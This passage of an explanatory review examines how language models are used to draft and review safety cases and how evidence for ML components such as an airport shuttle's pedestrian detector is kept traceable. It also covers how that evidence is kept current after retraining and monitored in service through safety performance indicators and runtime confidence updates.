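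Yu and colleagues had language models review four published safety cases in full, including the one for Apollo and one for a pump that gives patients pain relief. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether the diagram obeys the rules, whether the meaning is complete and clear, and whether the argument is convincing. Reviewing each case against each criterion with four models, three wordings of the instructions and five repetitions produced 960 reviews.

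On a scale from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors), the models' average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models hardly agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was negative in nine of twelve comparisons and never above 0.15. Kappa somewhat understates how close the ratings were, because it treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement. Even so, an assessor could not rely on a rating that depends so much on which model produced it.

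The written comments were more useful than the ratings. One author scored how informative they were, on a scale where 1 is best. Average scores ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with plain instructions, and from 1.1 to 2.05 with instructions that broke the review into steps. Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the model. In one good example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" in the pump's case had nothing supporting it, and suggested evidence to add.

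An ordinary program can find every unsupported claim by following the lines in the diagram. It can also find duplicate labels, which the language models sometimes failed to list in full. The models also referred to elements that don't exist. A sensible tool would use conventional software to check the diagram's rules and a language model for questions about meaning.

Yu and colleagues could not calculate what share of the real flaws in these cases the models found, because nobody had a list of them. That share is also unknown for human reviewers. The team concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews.

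The models in all these studies are old:

| Study | What the language model did | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gohar and Lutz | Found defeaters | GPT-3.5 |
| Odu and colleagues | Drafted a case from a pattern | GPT-4o |
| Ikhwantri and Marijan | Wrote the cases to be recognised | GPT-4o |
| Yu and colleagues | Reviewed cases | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues | Drafted arguments from company documents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |

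The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Even the study from August 2026 used a fairly small model, which could run locally to keep confidential documents on the team's own computers. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to current ability. Current models probably invent fewer elements and notice more assumptions. But better models don't fix the weaknesses in the experiments, such as scoring a draft by how closely it resembles a flawed human case.

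### The NASA critique

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), reached a similar verdict on the earlier studies. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* surveyed 14 works that proposed using language models for safety cases and found that only eight described any test of whether the idea works. Four works tested a model's knowledge of the notation, for example by asking how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, so a model could give them without being able to argue that an aircraft is safe.

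Six works compared a model's output with an argument or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the human examples came from papers older than the models, so the models may have reproduced them from their training data. This objection applies to the collider example in *CoDefeater*, but less to the drone battery example, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently created. Graydon and Lehman also object that the examples were small and left out most of what real certification requires, so they are not evidence that a model can handle a full safety argument. This second objection applies to both the collider and the battery.

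Graydon and Lehman also ask what a search for defeaters adds to an ordinary hazard analysis. All five new defeaters for the drone are ways for the battery to run down, which a hazard analysis should find anyway. A fair test would compare the language model with engineers who have a good checklist of common defeaters, which takes almost no effort to use.

Part of Graydon and Lehman's critique rests on the view that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. They therefore expect the models to do badly on unusual cases. They searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which probably stands for programmable electronic systems, and the AI-written summary explained the term as personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. This part of the critique is the most dated, because how often a model is wrong has to be measured, whatever its relation to truth,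 and the error rate changes with each generation of models.

Graydon and Lehman's argument about people depends less on the model. If software drafts the safety argument, engineers have to check a draft instead of writing one, and nobody knows how well they do that. Checking may also tempt them to take shortcuts. Graydon and Lehman think the savings will be small, because software saves only the typing and not the thinking, which is the hard part of a safety case.

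Software can probably save reviewers substantial work even when a person has to check its answers. Finding the one document in 400 that describes an old version of the system takes a person days of reading but little thought, and anyone can confirm the finding in a minute. The savings are probably much smaller for tasks such as deciding whether a list of hazards is complete, where checking the software's answer takes as much thought as producing one.

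### Coherent documents that nobody understands

Engineers may also learn about a system by writing its safety case. In a 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield distinguished between producing good cases because of the struggle and producing them despite it. Software that removes the struggle saves effort, but it also removes a benefit if the struggle helps people produce good cases.

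*Understanding* develops the worry. Bloomfield argues that automation can make safety cases faster to produce and more consistent while fewer people understand the system, its assumptions and its remaining risks. Research on programming with AI calls a similar effect "epistemic debt": the program grows faster than its authors' knowledge of how it works, and they pay for this when they have to correct it. Bloomfield and colleagues looked for defeaters to their own claim that automation helps and identified five main ones. The shuttle examples are invented:

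| Defeater | What could happen with the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Unreliable language models | The argument looks right but omits the doors, and reviewers don't notice |
| Too few theories | Nobody has encoded how to argue about driverless shuttles, so the tool saves no time |
| Theories that are hard to understand | Checking the rule about track tests takes as much work as reviewing the whole case |
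| Poorer reviews | Reviewers receive a finished case and skip the discussion in which someone would have mentioned snow |
| Loss of contact with reality | The case is consistent, but the drivers of baggage carts on the service road ignore the rules it assumes |

The last defeater is the hardest to find by reading, because the document contains no contradiction. Somebody has to visit the service road.

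Bloomfield proposes two new documents. An Understanding Basis would be a structured argument that the people making a particular decision understand enough to make it. Each of them would also write a Personal Understanding Statement, setting out what they understand about the system and the evidence, which doubts remain, and why their understanding is sufficient. The process would also include "designed friction", meaning pauses and questions that keep reviewers from simply accepting what the software produced.

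These proposals are at an early stage, and they take up some of the time that automation saves. A busy assessor could also have a language model write the Personal Understanding Statement. Bloomfield's proposed tests for reviewers are harder to evade. An examiner could give reviewers a plausible argument with a planted flaw, have them retell a formal argument as a plain story, or take away the software and ask them to defend their decision. Planting flaws would also begin to provide the missing data on how often reviewers detect them, with and without software.

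People can produce unread documents without AI, as they did with the Nimrod safety case. That case took years to prepare, but software could produce a more polished one in an afternoon. Its length and consistency would then no longer be even weak evidence that somebody had thought about the aircraft.

Not using the software has risks too, because tired reviewers also miss things in long documents. In the 2025 talk, Bloomfield expected that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it. This should happen first for searches whose results a person can quickly confirm, such as finding every cited test report that describes the wrong software version.

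## Keeping evidence traceable and current after release

A program can flag test reports for the wrong software version only if each report records the version it tested. An outsider can audit a safety case if they can trace each claim to its evidence, see which model, data and tool versions produced that evidence, and repeat the check.

An auditable case need not be public, since an assessor can examine confidential records under an agreement. A developer could be transparent and publish all the code and images, but still make an audit impossible by not recording which weights produced which results. Auditable evidence can also support a wrong conclusion. Anyone could recalculate the stop-sign detector's average precision and get the same answer, even if the detector misses too many signs. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) also separates traceability from explainability.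 Traceability means someone can reconstruct how the developers used their data, whether or not anyone can interpret the network's decisions.

### Recording where evidence came from

Provenance records usually rely on hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents. Changing one pixel in an image changes its hash. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, is poorly suited to huge image collections, so many teams add Data Version Control (DVC), which stores the hashes of large files alongside the code. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the field, describes LIFEDATA, a system that uses both tools to record the labels and who made them. If an auditor finds that one annotator labelled children as adults, the team can find everything else that person labelled.

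*Atlas* (2025) adds digital signatures. Software signs a record of each step, such as cleaning the data or training the network, and submits it to a log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can work backwards from the finished weights to the original data. If somebody later replaces the training set, the new set's hash won't match the recorded one.

A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the test it describes was any good. The records can also be too coarse. *Fine-Grained Traceability* finds that existing systems either keep detailed histories that outsiders can't verify, or protect logs that leave out what happened to individual samples. With the second kind of log, a developer could prove that a data set is unchanged but not that a particular test image stayed out of training.

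### Retraining the shuttle's detector for night service

Suppose the airport shuttle has approval for daylight only, and its developers retrain the pedestrian detector with night images so that it can run after dark. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a UN document on AI in vehicles that treats any retrained system as a new version, which needs validation and assessment again. Much of the repeat work can be automatic:

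| Claim | Effect of the change | What software can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds people by day | The old results describe the old weights | Rerun the daytime tests and list the new misses | Decide whether the new misses matter |
| The detector finds people at night | There is no evidence yet | Run the tests once the images exist | Collect and label images, and choose the hard cases |
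| Small changes to an image don't change the answer | The old proofs cover the old weights | Rerun the solver | Decide what to do about time-outs |
| The shuttle stops before it reaches a person | The old track tests used the old weights, in daylight | Repeat the runs in simulation | Repeat the track tests in the dark |
| The hazard list is complete | Headlight glare and dark clothing are new | Find requirements that mention light | Redo the hazard analysis |
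| The doors stay shut while the shuttle moves | The test results still apply | Confirm that the door software is the same | Check that darkness adds no new door hazard |

The first row requires human judgement even if the overall score stays the same. The old and new networks might each find 9,700 of 10,000 people in the daytime images, while the new one misses 200 people whom the old one found. A program can list those 200 images, but a person has to notice that most show wheelchairs. The hidden test images also stop being independent evidence if the developers retrain 20 times and keep the network that scores best on them, because the images have then helped to choose the network.

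In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues write that current practice would require a full reassessment and a new safety case after any retraining. They propose redoing only the affected parts, and link this to transfer learning, in which developers freeze some of a network's layers and retrain the rest. Developers could then keep the evidence about the old data, but would need to redo the performance tests, because changing only the last layers can change the network's output for any image. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to assess the impact of a change, since this requires understanding why the original argument was convincing.

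Other researchers have automated parts of that assessment. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a semi-automated tool for arguments that the data are sufficient. When the range of possible inputs changes, as when night is added to day, the tool works out the effect on data sets and performance requirements and recommends actions to the engineers. It was demonstrated on a pedestrian detector for automated driving, but one demonstration can't establish how often the tool would overlook an affected claim.

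*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes turning each piece of evidence into a formula or a measurement and tagging it with terms such as "braking distance". In the prototype, which concerns a driverless factory vehicle, one claim is that a false alarm is harmless because any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. Vehicles in the first factory might keep three metres apart and need two metres to stop. If the trucks in a second factory need four, the formula becomes false, and the tool can mark that evidence in red. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If all the evidence still holds, engineers only update the stored values. If some fails, they may be able to restore it, for example with more data. If the argument's structure no longer fits, people probably have to rewrite it.

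A tag search can't find a link that nobody tagged. If the shuttle's door argument depends on staff being able to see the doorway but is tagged only "door", a search for "light" will miss it.

### When an old result may stand

Rerunning every test after every small edit wastes time. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines when an old result may count for a new release. The result must be an unexpired pass issued by an authorised signer, and the rules for that test must be the same. The hashes of the intended use and every declared input must also match. Adding night driving to the intended use therefore invalidates every earlier record, even the one for the door lock.

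They built a release gate, a program that blocks a release if any required result fails these conditions, and tried to get past it in nine ways, such as submitting results from an earlier version. The gate stopped eight of these attempts. A gate that checked only for signed passes stopped three, and one that relied on the schedule of tests stopped one. The attempt that got past all three gates used an undeclared input.

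To find out how common undeclared inputs are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public projects that use DVC. Reusing results when their declared inputs hadn't changed avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of the changes, this meant reusing a result even though related code or settings had changed. This happened in 31% of the projects. They checked 40 of these cases by hand and found a real undeclared input in 36. Model evaluation steps were the most exposed. For example, an evaluation script might import an undeclared file that defines how much two boxes must overlap to count as a detection. If someone tightens that definition, the old score stays in the safety case.

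When software automatically included all the code a step imports in its declared inputs, the share of changes that reused outdated results fell to 0.4%, and reusing results still avoided 81.6% of the work. The projects were public, not industrial, and the analysis can't detect every hidden input. Developers can also rerun a random sample of the reused tests, but if they rerun 10% each time, a faulty declaration that affects ten releases has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of escaping every check.

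### A safety case that follows each new version

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching the safety case to the software that builds and releases a model. The case is built from machine-readable assertions, each containing a property, a metric, a value, the hash of the tested item and the test conditions. When a component changes, the software follows the links to everything that depends on it and rechecks only those parts. A gate then compares the result with a written policy and allows or blocks the release.

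The only case study is a walk-through of a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers add 2,000 documents rated 80% accurate to 8,000 rated 95%, and the software calculates a new accuracy of 92% by weighted average. Averaging this way would be dangerous for the shuttle. If 95% of the labels on 8,000 daytime images are right but only 80% of the labels on 2,000 night images are, the average is also 92%, and a policy requiring 90% would accept the night data.

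Another rule, which Zhao calls conservative, gives a pair of models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores. If the models score 0.8 and 0.6, the pair gets 0.6. But if they fail on different images and the pair is right only when both models are, its true score could be as low as 0.4.

After release, monitoring shows that the chatbot's rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy calls for an alert above 3% and an automatic return to the previous version above 4%. The likely cause is that users have begun asking about topics the documents hardly cover, so the previous version would probably do no better. Automatically returning the shuttle to its previous version during a night run would restore a network trained only on daylight. Zhao does include human judgement, as the policy can require an expert to sign a review before release when a property is hard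 to measure.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case can become outdated even if the network doesn't change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists recalibrated sensors, new users and new tasks among the changes that can make a claim invalid without causing an obvious failure. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to address this problem. Dynamic assurance cases, the more general form, use operational data to update the argument or the confidence in it. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could also use measures of this confidence during operation to switch to a backup when assurance in a learned component falls too low.

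The usual link between the data and the argument is a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity that belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. UL 4600 requires such indicators. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, and leading indicators are meant to give warning beforehand. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. The shuttle might have these:

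| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops before it reaches a person | Contacts with people | Any | Lagging |
| The detector finds people early enough | Share of people first detected within 15 metres | 1% | Leading |
| False alarms are rare | Emergency stops for no visible reason | One in 1,000 km | Leading |

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible responses to a violation. Engineers may correct the safety case or retrain the network. Meanwhile, the operator may lower the speed, close some routes or ground the whole fleet.

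A single violation is weaker evidence than the definition implies. If the detector is truly late for only 0.5% of people, it will still be late for two or more people in about 9% of batches of 100, and so exceed the 1% threshold. Larger batches cause fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real problem. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that a monitor may also be unable to determine with certainty whether a condition such as rain is present, and that most monitors report only whether the system has violated a limit, without estimating the probability of failure.

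### Updating confidence while the car drives

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no signal with a gradual one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They use subjective logic, the system of belief, disbelief and uncertainty described earlier. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty to account for doubts about the data.

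In a driving simulator, a monitor then checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. Adding a batch with one bad frame to the test results would lower the original belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555, so the method also applies a penalty that moves part of the belief directly to disbelief. If the share moved equals the disbelief from the ten frames, here 1/12, belief falls to 0.876. Returning to 0.95 would then take about 3,600 frames without a violation, or six minutes at ten frames a second.

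In the simulations, belief fell after violations, recovered slowly, and rose during a stretch without violations. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it supplied few frames. The rule reacts as its designers intended, but they did not test whether the updated belief predicts the detector's later performance. The belief is better read as an alarm level than as a probability. With one bad frame in every ten, the penalty would reduce it to about 0.40 within 100 frames, even though 90 of them were fine. The method also treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, although they often show the same cones.

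The choice of indicator causes a more serious problem. A detector that misses four cones out of ten in every frame never reaches the limit of one half, so belief in its accuracy keeps rising. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would strengthen the claim that the detector finds them. Counting only frames that contain cones would fix this second fault. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real use.

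### Linking uncertainty to hazards

A network may seem equally sure of its answer on a dry road and in fog, although fog makes an error more likely. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, bring such conditions into the calculation. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. The method works as follows:

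1. Analysts start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian behind an object, and draw a fault tree of its causes.
2. They attach measurable conditions to the causes, such as at least 0.77 centimetres of rain an hour for "heavy rain".
3. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulation can refine them.
4. They add the detector's own uncertainty. The software runs it several times with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary.
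5. As the car drives, sensors supply the weather, road type and speed, and the software recalculates the confidence.

The conditions link a drop in confidence to a hazard that engineers can address, for instance by lowering the speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a simulator but did not report whether high scores coincided with correct detections.

A program used simulation traces to learn when the car is inside its operational design domain. Some of the limits it learned show why people need to review them. In one set of conditions, one rule puts the car inside the domain at up to 43.79 km/h and outside it above that, but another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if there is not too much rain. The two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. Even if the first rule was meant to stop where the second begins, the car would be outside the domain at 50 km/h and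 inside it at 60.

The measure of data completeness is also doubtful, because it divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the data set. A set with 5,000 night images out of 10,000 scores 0.5 for night driving. Adding 10,000 daytime images halves the score, even though the number of night images is unchanged.

### What the monitors miss, and who holds the data

Indicators catch only what somebody chose to measure. If nobody thought of people lying on the road, no indicator counts them. Ratiu and colleagues address this with additional indicators that check whether the existing ones are adequate. One raises an alarm if a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, which shows that the set was inadequate. Because this alarm follows a loss, it can only help prevent later ones. Another raises an alarm when a high-level indicator fails without warning from those below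 it, which may happen before anyone is hurt.

Most indicators also require a record of what was really there. In the cone experiment, the simulator supplied the position of every cone, so misses could be counted, but a real car has no such list. Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect checks. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames probably indicates a fault, as does a 30 mph sign detected on a British motorway. Neither check catches a person the detector never picked up. Catching that error requires another source, such as radar, that doesn't fail in the same conditions.

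The monitor may itself be a learned component, like the network that made SMIRK reject the construction worker. Even a conventional monitor may become less effective as further training improves the main network, a risk that Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) describe in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and its monitor catches 90. If retraining removes 80 of the errors the monitor would have caught, the monitor catches only 10 of the remaining 20, and ten errors still go uncaught. Developers can test the network and its monitor together after each retraining and use simple sensors where possible, such as the moisture sensor that Picardi and colleagues suggest for detecting fog.

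The developer usually holds the data and can decide what to record. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that whoever is authorised to run a test reports the result honestly. Signing a log makes its records hard to change later, but it can't guarantee that they were reported honestly or reveal events that were never logged. Outsiders can check some of the developer's records against other sources, as when researchers compare a company's crash reports with those of the police, but near misses rarely appear in such sources.

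The UN working groups have discussed several parts of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Canadian paper from November 2025 on verifying the traceability of safety claims. In December 2025, industry associations submitted proposals on how developers should keep the data that validate their simulations, and on confidentiality when reporting events on the road. Confidentiality protects trade secrets but also limits who can repeat a check, so independent assessors need access even where the public has none. The successor group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the agenda includes safety cases and in-service monitoring.
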